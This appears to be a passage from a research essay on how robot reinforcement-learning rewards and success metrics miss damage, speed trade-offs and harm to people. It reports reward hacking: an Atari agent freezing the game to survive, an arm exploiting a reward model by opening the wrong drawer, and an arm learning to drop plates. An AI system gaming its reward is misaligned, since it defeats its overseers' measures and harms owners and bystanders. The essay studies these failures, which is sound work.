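Sometimes what a measure leaves out improves along with what it counts. Pan and colleagues trained networks on an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded the networks for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's ordinary score as the true aim. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so both the reward and the score rose. The same could happen with a robot if a steadier grip both prevents dropped cups and protects their handles. But the link can break when a system finds another way to earn the reward. Some of the networks found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could stay alive without playing.

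Hardware can also limit the damage. The simulated scratching robot could press with 3,000 newtons because nothing in the simulation stopped it, but most arms built to work beside people are far too weak to push that hard. A weak motor protects the patient even when the designer has forgotten about force. It doesn't prevent harms that take little force, such as knocking a cup of hot tea into someone's lap.

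The remaining way to avoid this harm is to optimise only weakly. In the parcel example, stopping training at a speed of 2 gives the best result, even though the reward leaves out damage entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for small changes. If the objective contains the attributes people currently care about most, and the robot gives up nothing without gaining from it, the first improvements in the score are real improvements.

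Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a flawed reward harder does harm. They generated thousands of small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and optimised flawed rewards with increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The problems and rewards were random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a robot engineer's reward would fail, but it shows that a fall is far from inevitable. They also worked out a rule for stopping before the fall, but using it requires knowing the most that the flawed reward could differ from the true one.

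*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much more powerful systems. It gives conditions under which a highly capable system pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid with an untrained network falls over and stays down. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful.

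Nobody can tell that 2 is the right speed for the parcels without knowing roughly how much damage speed does, and nobody measured that. An owner could run the arm at several speeds and count the broken parcels, but the owner would then have measured the damage and could include it in the reward.

Weak optimisation also fails if the harmful behaviour scores well from the start. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from a reward model, a trained network that scores the arm's attempts from camera images. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and in 14.1 per cent it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the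 task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the reward model | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The reward model gave low scores to most failures, in which the arm achieved little, but it scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Suppose training doubles the odds of both kinds of opened drawer relative to the other failures. The starting shares of 17.2 per cent successes, 14.1 per cent wrong drawers and 68.7 per cent other failures become 34.4, 28.2 and 68.7, or about 26, 21 and 52 per cent of the new total. This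 is close to the simulation's final result of 27 per cent successes and 25 per cent wrong drawers. Milder training would have raised both shares by less, but there is no early stage at which only the successes rise.

Luo and colleagues also used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube while a decoy stood nearby. They predicted that training would make the arm stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that ended with the decoy on the block rose from 20 to 69 per cent, and it did not rise in the other two.

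## How are robots rewarded for speed?

A robot that earns the same reward for a slow success as for a quick one has no incentive to work faster. *BEE* (2026) used such a reward to train real arms to charge a phone, hang up a snack and place a bowl. The arm earns 0 at every step until it completes the task, then earns 1, and the attempt ends. If training simply adds up these rewards, an arm that takes ten seconds and an arm that takes a minute both earn 1.

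Engineers who want speed either change the reward or compare several policies and keep the fastest one that works. Both approaches also determine, often unintentionally, how many extra failures are acceptable for a given time saving. Suppose one packing arm takes 20 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while another takes 10 seconds and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, with failed attempts lasting as long as successful ones. The form of the reward, along with constants that may have nothing to do with packing, determines which arm scores better.

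### Charging for time

One method is to charge the robot for every step. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses this reward:

reward = −1 for each step, then 0 at the end for success or −C for failure

A success after 200 steps earns −200, and a failure after 200 steps earns −200 − C. Without C, an arm could maximize its reward by dropping the object immediately, because that would end the attempt and stop the per-step penalties.

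C also sets the price of a failure in units of time. If each second costs 1, the average totals for the packing arms are:

slow arm = −20 − 0.05C

fast arm = −10 − 0.20C

The fast arm scores better if C is below about 67, so a designer who picks 100 instead of 50 will get the slow arm. In *π∗0.6*, C is a large constant that ensures failed attempts have low values. That is sensible for training, but C is unrelated to what a failure costs the owner. It is the same whether the robot puts a coffee cup in the wrong place or smashes it.

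This reward affects the policy through a second network, which learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each action is then labeled by whether it led to a better result than predicted. The policy trains on both good and bad actions along with their labels, then runs with the label set to "positive". An action that scratches the counter without delaying the coffee gets the same label as one that leaves the counter alone, unless scratches tend to come before failures.

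Another method is to discount later rewards. Each step multiplies the reward still to come by a factor γ slightly below 1, so a success after T steps is worth γ^T. If γ is 0.99, a success is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. Failure carries no penalty beyond the lost reward, so an arm that takes 50 steps and succeeds 61 per cent of the time scores about as well as one that takes 100 steps and never fails.

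For a given γ, a discount favours speed more strongly when steps are shorter. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, the slow packing arm scores 0.78 and the fast one 0.72. With ten steps per second and the same γ, the slow arm scores 0.13 and the fast one 0.29. The ranking reverses even though only the rate at which the arms receive commands has changed.

### A bonus for moving fast

*SpeedTuning* pays for speed directly. It takes a policy that has learned a task by imitation, leaves it unchanged, and trains a second policy to choose how fast to play back the next few movements. At each step the reward is:

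reward = α × v^β + (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Here v is the speed as a multiple of the original, α sets the weight of the speed bonus, and β sets how steeply the bonus rises with speed.

A bonus paid at every step contains a trap, because a faster arm takes fewer steps. If a movement takes N steps at the original speed, it takes N/v steps at speed v, so:

total bonus = (N/v) × α × v^β = αN × v^(β−1)

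If β is 1, the arm's total bonus is αN at any speed, because doubling the speed doubles the bonus per step but halves the number of steps. If β is 0, the total is αN/v, so the arm earns more by moving slowly. Moving faster raises the total only if β is above 1.

This derivation assumes that an attempt ends when the task is complete. If every attempt instead lasted a fixed number of steps, T, the total with β at 1 would be αvT, which does rise with speed. *SpeedTuning* gives αvT for an arm moving at constant speed. It does not state how attempts end, though its phrase "terminal success rewards" suggests that they end at success.

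The main experiments set β to 2, which rewards speed in both cases. In tests on a simulated tea bag, setting β to 1 gave less acceleration than 2, and setting it to 0 made training less stable, which broadly fits the derivation. With β at 1, discounting still weakly rewards speed, because the same bonus is worth more when it comes sooner. But setting β to 3 also gave less acceleration than 2, which the derivation does not explain.

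Even with β at 2, the bonus is not proportional to the time saved. For a movement of 100 steps, the total bonus is 100α at the original speed, 200α at double, 300α at triple and 400α at quadruple. Going from single to double speed adds the same 100α as going from triple to quadruple, although the first change saves 50 steps and the second only about 8. The robot therefore earns just as much for speeding up when it is already moving fast, where there is little time left to save and any collision would be hardest.

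The arm also receives the bonus when it fails. Suppose it misses an object and keeps moving at four times the original speed until it reaches a limit of 500 steps. Without discounting, it receives 16α × 500 = 8,000α. If it instead completes the task in 200 steps at 2.5 times the original speed, it receives 1,250α + 1. Success gives a higher total reward only if α is below 1/6,750. Discounting would narrow the gap, but the example helps explain why *SpeedTuning* found that a large β lowered success.

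With suitable settings, the method sped up all six tasks by more than 2.4 times, three in simulation and three on a real two-armed robot. Pouring almonds took 200 steps instead of 500. The robot opened the container and picked up the can quickly, slowed down to pour, and then sped up again. The method's success rate was slightly lower in the real tasks, where each result comes from only 20 attempts and training had not finished.

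The robot learned to slow down when pouring because rushing could ruin the task. The same reward would not make it slow down near a wine glass that isn't part of the task.

### Speed without a speed bonus

In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) made robots faster using only a reward of 1 for success and a discount. They argued that the main obstacle is a lack of fast examples. A policy that imitates slow demonstrations rarely tries a fast movement, so it cannot learn that fast movements bring more reward. They therefore sped up the demonstrations by random factors of up to three before the policy imitated them. The resulting policy moved at many speeds and often failed, and reinforcement learning then favoured the movements that led to success soonest.

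In simulation, the trained policies ran two to three times faster with success rates above 99 per cent. Nam and colleagues also tested *SpeedTuning*, which had appeared at a 2025 conference. On the block-lifting task, it never reached one and a half times the original speed with 99 per cent success. A plausible reason is that *SpeedTuning* can change only the speed of a movement, whereas *SpeedAug* can also change the movement itself. The comparison deserves some caution because Nam and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

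With 16 minutes of practice, a real robot arm that put small wooden blocks into a box improved from 11.4 to 20.8 successes a minute. A person watched and ended the run if the arm collided hard with the table, the box or a block. This penalised collisions, even though the reward had no term for them, because the arm lost the rewards it could have earned for further blocks. The number of resets per success did not rise as the arm sped up.

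*SpeedAug* failed about 1,400 times while learning to lift blocks twice as fast with 99 per cent success, compared with 5,500 times for training that started from the slow demonstrations. On real hardware, the owner would pay for whatever those failures broke, but a score for the finished policy does not include the failures.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* uses no reward for speed. Its model learns how fast people move a handheld gripper along each part of a path, then retimes slow robot demonstrations to match before a policy imitates them. On a real arm, the time to stack three cups fell from 6.02 seconds to 3.50, with 29 successes in 30 attempts at each speed. The model took its pace for this task from the fastest quarter of the demonstrations, much as Taylor took his from first-class men, but a controller slowed the arm wherever that pace exceeded what the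 motors could do. Training only on the fastest quarter produced just 9 successes in 30 attempts.

The same work also measured how violently the robot moved in 120 simulated tasks. The last column gives the square of the robot's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), summed over the whole movement, in thousands of m²/s⁵.

| Demonstration timing | Speed-up | Success | Peak hand speed | Squared jerk |
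|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 46.2% | 0.30 m/s | 0.31 |
| Original, sped up uniformly | 2.48 | 53.0% | 0.69 m/s | 2.41 |
| Retimed | 2.38 | 60.8% | 0.52 m/s | 1.16 |

Retiming produced roughly half the jerk of a uniform speed-up, but still almost four times as much as at the original speed. At its fastest, the retimed arm would hit an obstacle with about three times the energy of the original. The tasks had time limits, which may explain part of the rise in success. Nam and colleagues judged smoothness from the length and shape of the path, but an arm can follow a short path and still stop violently.

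### Average time and throughput

Many robot studies, including those of Nam and colleagues, report average time for successful attempts only. This can make a robot look faster when it has only become less reliable. Suppose an arm packs eight easy boxes in 10 seconds each and two awkward ones in 30 seconds each, for an average of 14 seconds. If it starts dropping the awkward boxes, the average falls to 10 seconds, even though the arm moves no faster.

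Something similar may have affected the cup-stacking results in *RePace*. A uniform speed-up cut the average time from 41.6 seconds to 26.8, while successes fell from 23 out of 32 to 20. The arm did move faster, but the two averages cover different attempts, so they don't show exactly how much time the speed-up saved on the same work. *FreeSpeed* warns that its own speed figures have this problem.

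Average time can also hide an improvement. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, trained robots in rounds and started many of the new attempts from the object positions where the robot had just failed. In simulation, the success rate rose by tens of percentage points over the rounds, while the average length of a successful attempt changed by less than a second. A manager who tracked only cycle time would have seen almost no progress. Ankile and colleagues therefore also reported throughput:

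throughput = successful completions ÷ total time, including time spent on failures

Throughput is a better measure, since the time spent on a failure now at least counts against the robot. But it can still favour careless speed, as it did with the packing arms.

| In one hour | Slow arm | Fast arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 360 |
| Successes | 171 | 288 |
| Failures | 9 | 72 |

The fast arm packs 117 more boxes and fails 63 more times. It is the better arm only if the loss from a failure is less than 117 ÷ 63, or about 1.86, times the value of a success. The fast arm is probably the better choice if a failure means dropping a pair of socks, but probably not if it means breaking a bottle over the rest of the order. An owner who has not measured the damage cannot tell which case applies, and choosing the policy with the highest throughput favours speed without taking that damage into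 account.

The ranking also depends on whether the clock keeps running while someone clears up after a failure. If each failure takes another minute to clear, the slow arm packs about 149 boxes an hour and the fast one about 131. The slow arm packs more whenever clearing up takes longer than about 43 seconds. A laboratory that stops the clock between attempts could therefore choose the fast arm, even though a warehouse would do better with the slow one.

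The retiming study uses a stricter measure called throughput with regret, which can fall below zero. An arm that folded a towel in 4 of 30 attempts scored −4.02 successes a minute. The published scores closely fit a rule that adds 1 ÷ (time taken) for each success, subtracts 1 ÷ (time limit) for each failure, and averages over all attempts. Under this rule, a failure never subtracts more than an average success adds, so the fast packing arm would still score higher under any time limit long enough for both arms.

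### The longer list for walking robots

Rewards for walking robots usually count many more costs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and raised platforms. The main part of its reward has 20 terms, only two of which measure whether the robot moves and turns at the commanded speeds. The term for speed across the ground is:

exp(−(speed error)² ÷ 0.25)

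This equals 1 at the commanded speed and falls to 0.37 if the robot is half a metre per second too slow or too fast. A robot that goes faster than commanded therefore loses reward, whereas the bonus in *SpeedTuning* keeps rising with speed.

Most of the other terms concern how the robot moves. These are some of the penalties:

| What the robot loses reward for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Using motor torque | −0.6 |
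| Exceeding a joint's position limits | −1.5 |
| Exceeding a motor's torque limit | −6.0 |
| Bringing a foot down fast | −1.3 |
| Letting a foot slip while it bears weight | −0.2 |
| Stumbling | −2.0 |

The weights do not rank the harms by importance, because the terms measure different quantities on different scales.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list. Its 100-kilogram humanoid loses reward for using energy, for landing with a force above 1,100 newtons on a foot, and for bringing a foot down faster than 1.5 metres per second. The force limit is only about 12 per cent above the robot's weight, and the penalty for exceeding it grows with the square of the excess force.

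Cha and colleagues explain that such terms help a policy trained in simulation to work on a real robot. They add that a humanoid can walk in many lopsided or unstable ways, and that designing rewards to prevent this takes expertise and much work. The lists therefore look like a record of penalties that engineers learned to add. Stamping across a floor does a simulated robot no harm, but it wears out a real robot's joints or makes it fall over. The reward for the humanoid that walked with a twisted waist was missing just one such penalty. Yu and colleagues' reward would discourage that posture, because it penalises joints for moving away from their default positions.

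But these penalties all concern the robot's own body, balance and footing. Neither list has a term for a person standing nearby or a damaged stair. This may be because engineers have to repair the robot themselves, so they soon find out when it is damaging itself.

Some rewards for robot arms count effects on other objects. The simulated tasks in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) include penalties for unnecessary motion and for disturbing protected objects. But the final evaluation checks conditions such as whether an object reached its goal, not the training reward. A robot can therefore disturb protected objects and still count as successful, unless the task's conditions cover those objects too.

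### What companies report

Public figures for working robots are simpler than any of these rewards. In December 2026, Boston Dynamics said that its Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were unloading about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). These totals show that the robots do useful work on a large scale, but not how long one robot takes per box, how often a person has to step in, how many hours the robots stand idle, or how many boxes they crush. At that volume, damaging one box in a thousand would mean about 800 damaged boxes a week.

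The box count also omits a safety benefit. Unloading trailers by hand involves repeated heavy lifting, sometimes in dangerous temperatures, so using robots may prevent back injuries. A company could support this claim by publishing injury figures for everyone who works around the robots, including people further along the line who may now have to handle boxes faster.

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots made by Figure AI move parts from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes BMW's logistics vice president, Ulrich Wieland, as saying "they're still slower than humans". The robots could catch up on speed and still drop more parts or need more help than humans do.

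Human help can change a robot's reported success rate a lot. While Ankile and colleagues were collecting training data, an operator stood by to take over whenever the robot went wrong, and together they completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts on three real tasks. Working alone at the end of training, the robot succeeded 76 per cent of the time at inserting a marker, 72 per cent at placing a nut on a peg, and 34 per cent at threading a cable through two clips. A company that counted only completed tasks could accurately report the 98 per cent without telling customers that the robot still needed an operator beside it.

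## What damage do robot success and speed scores miss?

A robot's task completion rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, regardless of what the robot breaks along the way. Most simulators can't measure this damage, because a simulated plate can hit the counter at any speed and stay whole. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage to two household simulators, which makes it possible to compare the task completion rate with a safe completion rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal with damage below a stated limit.

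### How a simulated glass breaks

Every object starts with a health of 100, and so does the robot. At each step, the program takes the forces pressing on an object and splits them into a part along the direction in which the object is accelerating and a part across it. A knock mostly produces the first kind. Squeezing an egg mostly produces the second, because the forces are large but the egg hardly moves. The program then calculates:

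load = α × (force along the acceleration) + β × (force across it)

damage = Λ × (load − threshold) if the load is above the threshold, otherwise 0

The object's health falls by the amount of damage. α and β set how heavily knocks and squeezes count for that object, and Λ sets how fast the damage grows past the threshold. Similar formulas cover heat, frost and spilled water.

A wine glass has a threshold of 15 newtons and a Λ of 100, and knocks count in full. A 15-newton knock does no damage, but at 16 newtons the glass loses all 100 points in a single step. A coffee cup has a threshold of 150 newtons and a Λ of 1, so it loses one point from a 151-newton knock.

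Balaji and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and describe them as a user-editable stand-in for fragility. Some look arbitrary. For example, a beer bottle has the same threshold as the wine glass, while a wine bottle's is 50. Raising the beer bottle's threshold to 50 could improve a robot's safe completion rate even if the robot behaved exactly the same.

### Dropping the plate

In one test, a simulated arm starts out holding a plate above a counter and has to put it down in a marked area. The task reward includes a penalty at every step for the plate's distance from the target, and a large bonus for success. An arm trained from scratch on this reward learned to drop the plate, and it almost never completed the task safely. When Balaji and colleagues also subtracted twice the damage from the reward, the safe completion rate rose above 80 per cent.

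The arm drops the plate because of the distance penalty. Suppose the plate starts 30 centimetres up and the simulator takes 20 steps a second. A dropped plate lands in about 5 steps, at an average distance of 20 centimetres, for a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. Lowering it at 10 centimetres a second takes 60 steps at an average distance of 15 centimetres, for a penalty of 60 × 0.15 = 9 points. The bonus is the same either way, so dropping the plate scores 8 points more. Once damage counts double, a plate that loses all its health adds a penalty of 200 points, so lowering it scores far higher.

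Policies that learn by imitation can also cause damage while completing a task. One policy wiped a countertop successfully in every attempt, but only 35 per cent of attempts were safe. The expected damage in that task is to the robot, which can press too hard against the counter. Another policy moved a cup of water to its goal in every attempt, but only 20 per cent of attempts were safe. Further training with a damage penalty raised that to 100 per cent. The same kind of penalty helped less with a policy that put a cereal box on a shelf among bottles, raising safe completions from 13 to 33 per cent.

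Balaji and colleagues also tested Nvidia's GR00T as supplied, without training it on their tasks. These are five of the eight results:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Light a piece of wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

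Balaji and colleagues report 30 attempts per task, but every completion figure is a multiple of 4 per cent, which fits 25 attempts. (With 30 attempts, 92 per cent would mean 27.6 successes.) If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times, but only once safely. One safe attempt in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, so the 4 per cent figure is imprecise, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4 and 92 per cent.

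The tests also define "safe" differently. GR00T's attempts counted as safe only if they caused no damage, while attempts by the policies that wiped, poured and shelved counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A scratch that lowers an object's health by one point would therefore be unsafe only under GR00T's definition, so the 4 per cent and the 35 per cent are not directly comparable. But the average health of 34 in the microwave test shows that GR00T did much more than scratch things.

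The safe completion rate misses damage done in failed attempts, as the last row of the table shows. All of GR00T's completions there were safe, yet average health across all attempts was only 29. If health stayed near 100 in the fifth of attempts that were completed safely, it must have averaged about 12 in the failed ones. Two robots can have the same safe completion rate even if one does far more damage when it fails, so a full account has to include damage during failures.

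Object health could be read only in the simulator, so in tests on a real arm Balaji and colleagues looked for visible harm, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop. They compared two policies trained by imitation in simulation. One learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the objects' health. The other learned from a larger pool of demonstrations, after the researchers had discarded any in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made 10 attempts at shelving and 10 at pouring.

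| | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without damage information | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Trained on filtered demonstrations | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The completion rates differed by only one attempt, while unsafe behaviour fell from 15 attempts to 3, far more than chance would explain. But the sets of demonstrations differed in more than damage. Some demonstrations in the larger pool came from people who could watch the objects' health as they worked, and the extra data may also have helped.

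### Breaking a rule on the way to the goal

A health score based on force, heat and water would miss the mistake if a robot carried an open jar of beans across a table but held it gently. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches written rules to 200 simulated household tasks to catch this kind of mistake. The jar, for example, must stay on the table until its lid is closed, and must never fall or tip over. In another set of tasks, the robot must never touch the food. A program checks the rules at every step, separately from the goal, so an attempt can succeed and still break a rule.

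Peng and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations that all obeyed the rules, then ran each model 600 times under the conditions it had trained in. Between 6 and 21 per cent of the successful attempts broke a rule. That range understates the problem in most of the tasks, because one group, picking an object out of clutter, supplied most of the successes and no violations. Their full counts allow a comparison without it:

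| Model | All successes | Of these, broke a rule | Successes outside clutter | Of these, broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 192 | 16% | 58 | 52% |
| π0.5 | 191 | 6% | 59 | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 118 | 21% | 33 | 76% |
| SmolVLA | 57 | 21% | 13 | 92% |

A buyer who compared π0 and π0.5 only by number of successes would have no reason to prefer either, even though π0 broke a rule in 30 of its successes and π0.5 in 12.

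In the clutter tasks, none of 5,775 attempts broke a rule across trained and untrained models and all test conditions, which is a suspiciously good result. The tasks may be easy to do safely, but the rule for dry tableware covers only objects that fall to the floor or tilt by more than 45 degrees, so a cup could take a hard knock, stay upright and pass. Balaji and colleagues' force measurements might have caught some of those knocks.

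A safety score on its own is misleading in a different way, because a robot that does nothing breaks nothing. Before training, three of the models obeyed the rules in 78 to 83 per cent of attempts and succeeded in less than 2 per cent. Between half and four-fifths of those safe attempts were ones in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects:

share of attempts that break a rule = share that touch an object × share of those that break a rule

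The overall rate of rule-breaking is how often the robot touches something multiplied by how often it breaks a rule when it does. For π0, training changed this rate from 0.56 × 0.30, or 17 per cent, to 0.96 × 0.25, or 24 per cent. The robot became less likely to break a rule each time it touched something, but it broke more rules overall because it touched things more often. Injury statistics adjust for hours worked because longer hours can likewise raise the number of injuries even when each hour is safer.

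Telling the robot the rule helped only sometimes. When the researchers added the rule in plain English to the instructions, in both training and testing, three models handled the jar tasks more safely. Among attempts that touched an object, their safety rates rose by 11 to 13 percentage points. On tasks with stacked objects, the same change made two of the three models less safe. An instruction such as "don't break anything" is therefore unreliable protection, at least in models of this kind.

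Peng and colleagues also ran three of the models on a real arm, in twelve conditions that roughly matched simulated ones, with 30 attempts in each. Success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.88 for safe completions but only 0.09 for rule violations. Part of the mismatch may come from the judging, since a person scored the real attempts and a program scored the simulated ones. Even so, while simulation can show that a robot does damage as it succeeds, it may be a poor guide to how often that will happen in a real kitchen.

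### Falls, worn feet and hot motors

Even a measure designed to detect damage can miss harm to the robot. Balaji and colleagues count only a hundredth of the force of a knock to the robot and set the threshold at 70, so a knock directly along the line of acceleration would have to exceed 7,000 newtons before the robot lost any health. Those settings may suit an arm in a kitchen, but they would be poor for a humanoid that falls over.

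In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated such falls with the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. When the robot kept trying to walk as it fell, the peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons. A completion rate would count each fall as one failure, whether the robot landed on its thigh or its camera.

In one study, a network learned to recognise when a fall had become unavoidable and hand control to a second policy trained to land well. That policy's reward penalises overloaded joints and contact forces, with the forces weighted at 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins, and 0.5 for sturdy parts such as the torso. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy cut the average peak force by 68.3 per cent and the peak joint torque by 78.4 per cent, compared with trying to keep walking. The share of falls that hit the head or hands dropped from 99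 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

Letting the motors go nearly limp is a fairer comparison, because an engineer can do that without training anything. Peak force was 59 per cent lower and peak torque 57 per cent lower than with this simpler response.

On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured only impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. Impulse was 22.1 per cent lower than when the robot went limp, close to the 18 per cent reduction in a similar simulated measure. A robot that rolls as it lands can spread the same impulse over a longer time, which reduces the peak force that usually breaks parts. The hardware result is therefore compatible with the large reductions in force but does not confirm them.

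Meng and colleagues measured the impulse with motion-capture cameras because the robot's own sensors track its joint angles, joint speeds and body movement, but don't measure impact forces directly. The forces in the reward came from the simulator, so a robot training entirely in the real world would need extra sensors to learn from the same penalty. Force is also not quite the same as damage. With the protective policy, the most heavily loaded joint still reached 2.47 times its rated torque on average. Meng and colleagues say that motors can usually survive three to five times their rated torque for a moment, but a joint that survives one such fall may still fail after many.

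A robot can also wear itself out without falling. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot that learns to walk on real hardware in about an hour. Its reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the wanted direction. The simulated robot that inspired the design is also penalized for large actions and, optionally, for large external forces. Lupu and colleagues left out both penalties, and they note that external forces are difficult to measure on a real robot.

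Repairs and hardware changes keep a robot's score high, so its learning curve will show little sign of damage. One walking robot wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction under it. During development, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked and plastic gears wore down. A leg broke during one learning trial, and the researchers repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. They dealt with most of these failures by changing the hardware, such as by adding rubbery socks and strengthening the legs.

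This is weak evidence against the reward. Lupu and colleagues did not compare it with a gentler reward, and a robot trying random movements will strain its legs under almost any reward. The broken leg also had a missing screw. But the report does show that a robot's score can improve steadily as it learns to walk, even while it wears out its legs.

Heat is a clearer case, because the researchers could compare the load on each motor with its rating. They also built a cheaper version of the robot, weighing 0.98 kilograms, with smaller motors. When it stands on two legs with the lower legs at 45 degrees, each knee has to hold half the robot's weight on a 16-centimetre leg:

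torque = (0.98 × 9.81 ÷ 2) × 0.16 × sin 45° = 0.54 newton-metres

The motor's nominal torque is 0.28, so the knee needs almost twice what the motor can comfortably sustain. The knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings in early experiments. In a stress test, Lupu and colleagues loaded the robot so heavily that its joints could not move, and one knee motor shut down at 72°C after about half an hour. Walking is less severe than this test. The cheaper robot learned to walk in all five 80-minute trials, so anyone looking only at its final gait would not have known that its knees were overloaded.

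Heat is probably the closest thing a robot has to fatigue. A hot motor has to cool before it can work hard again, so a robot may need something like a rest allowance. A cycle time measured over ten minutes, starting with cold motors, does not include that allowance.

### Energy, noise and people nearby

Energy is easy to measure with a meter at the plug, and rewards for walking robots often penalize motor effort. A motor holding a heavy load in place does no mechanical work, because nothing moves, but it draws current and heats up. A penalty on electrical energy would therefore count the overloaded knee, which a penalty on mechanical work would miss. Neither *OOPSIEVERSE* nor *MANIGUARD* includes energy in its scores, so their results cannot show whether the more successful policies used more of it.

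Success and speed scores also miss noise. A microphone could measure it, but the harm depends on how close people are and how long they have to listen, which can't be determined from the robot's task alone. Penalties for bringing a foot down hard probably make a walking robot quieter, though engineers add them for other reasons.

A more serious omission is that neither test accounts for people. Balaji and colleagues give health scores to objects and the robot, and Peng and colleagues write rules about objects, so a policy could do well on both tests without ever having a person in its way. The simulated scratching robot did press dangerously hard on a patient, but one simulation is weak evidence of how often that happens.

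A faster arm hits a person harder, but the danger also depends on the arm's mass and what it is holding. A kitchen knife could injure someone at a speed where a soft gripper might do no harm.

Factories rely on safety standards rather than the robot's reward to protect people. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that industrial standards such as ISO 10218 govern physical safety, but that researchers mostly study them separately from learning methods. A fence can protect a worker from a robot whose reward ignores people. It is less useful in a home, and it does not help someone further along the line who has to keep up with a faster machine. Minor injuries were more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses, and a robot's success rate would not have recorded them.

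### What do the missed costs have in common?

Damage lowers a robot's score only if it appears before the test ends, is large enough to notice in one attempt, happens often enough to turn up in the test, and registers on some sensor. The person who designs the score also has to care about it. Scores therefore tend to miss damage that is delayed, cumulative, rare, undetected by sensors, or suffered by someone other than the designer.

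Delay between a mistake and the damage it causes is a particular problem in long tasks. Kim and colleagues describe how a planning mistake can cause no harm until the robot touches something much later, so the robot can look competent at each step while the risk builds up. A score for each step would reward the mistake, and even a score for the whole task would miss a cracked glass that breaks in the dishwasher a week later.

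Even a measure of damage can miss harm that builds up over time. The formula for a simulated object's health does not count loads below the threshold, however often they occur. A robot whose threshold is 70 could press on a counter with a load of 69 a million times and keep a health of 100. Real feet and gears, like people's backs, wear out under repeated loads that do no visible harm individually.

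Detecting rare harms takes more attempts than most robot studies make. If a robot injures someone or starts a fire once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 97 per cent chance that a test of 30 attempts will include no such accident. A fleet that does 1,000 tasks a day would average one a day. Testers can partly address this problem by recording near misses or measuring force, since hard contacts are more common than broken bones.

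Which damage goes undetected depends on the equipment. The dropped plate broke immediately in nearly every attempt, so the damage was neither delayed nor rare. An ordinary simulator would not have recorded it, only because its plates cannot break. Adding a damage measure fixed that, but the same measure is harder to obtain on a real robot, where most of the forces are unknown.

When a robot's damage affects someone other than its designer, better sensors may not help, because the designer has little reason to use them. For example, a customer pays to replace chipped plates, and a neighbour puts up with the noise.

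In the table below, "strong" means a controlled comparison showed a large difference, and "weak" means the evidence comes from single cases or from tests that did not compare rewards or policies.

| Cost in the labour record | Robot counterpart | How to sense it | Why scores miss it | Robot evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty clocks and misaddressed letters | Broken, toppled or wet objects | Force sensors, cameras, inspection afterwards | Unsensed; the owner pays | Strong in simulation; one small trial on a real arm |
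| Cars passed along unfinished | Skipped steps, such as moving an open jar | Cameras and written rules | Unsensed | Strong in simulation, but simulated rates did not predict real ones |
| Strained backs and wrists | Worn feet, gears and joints | Motor load, counts of movements, inspection | Delayed; cumulative | Weak: reports of failures |
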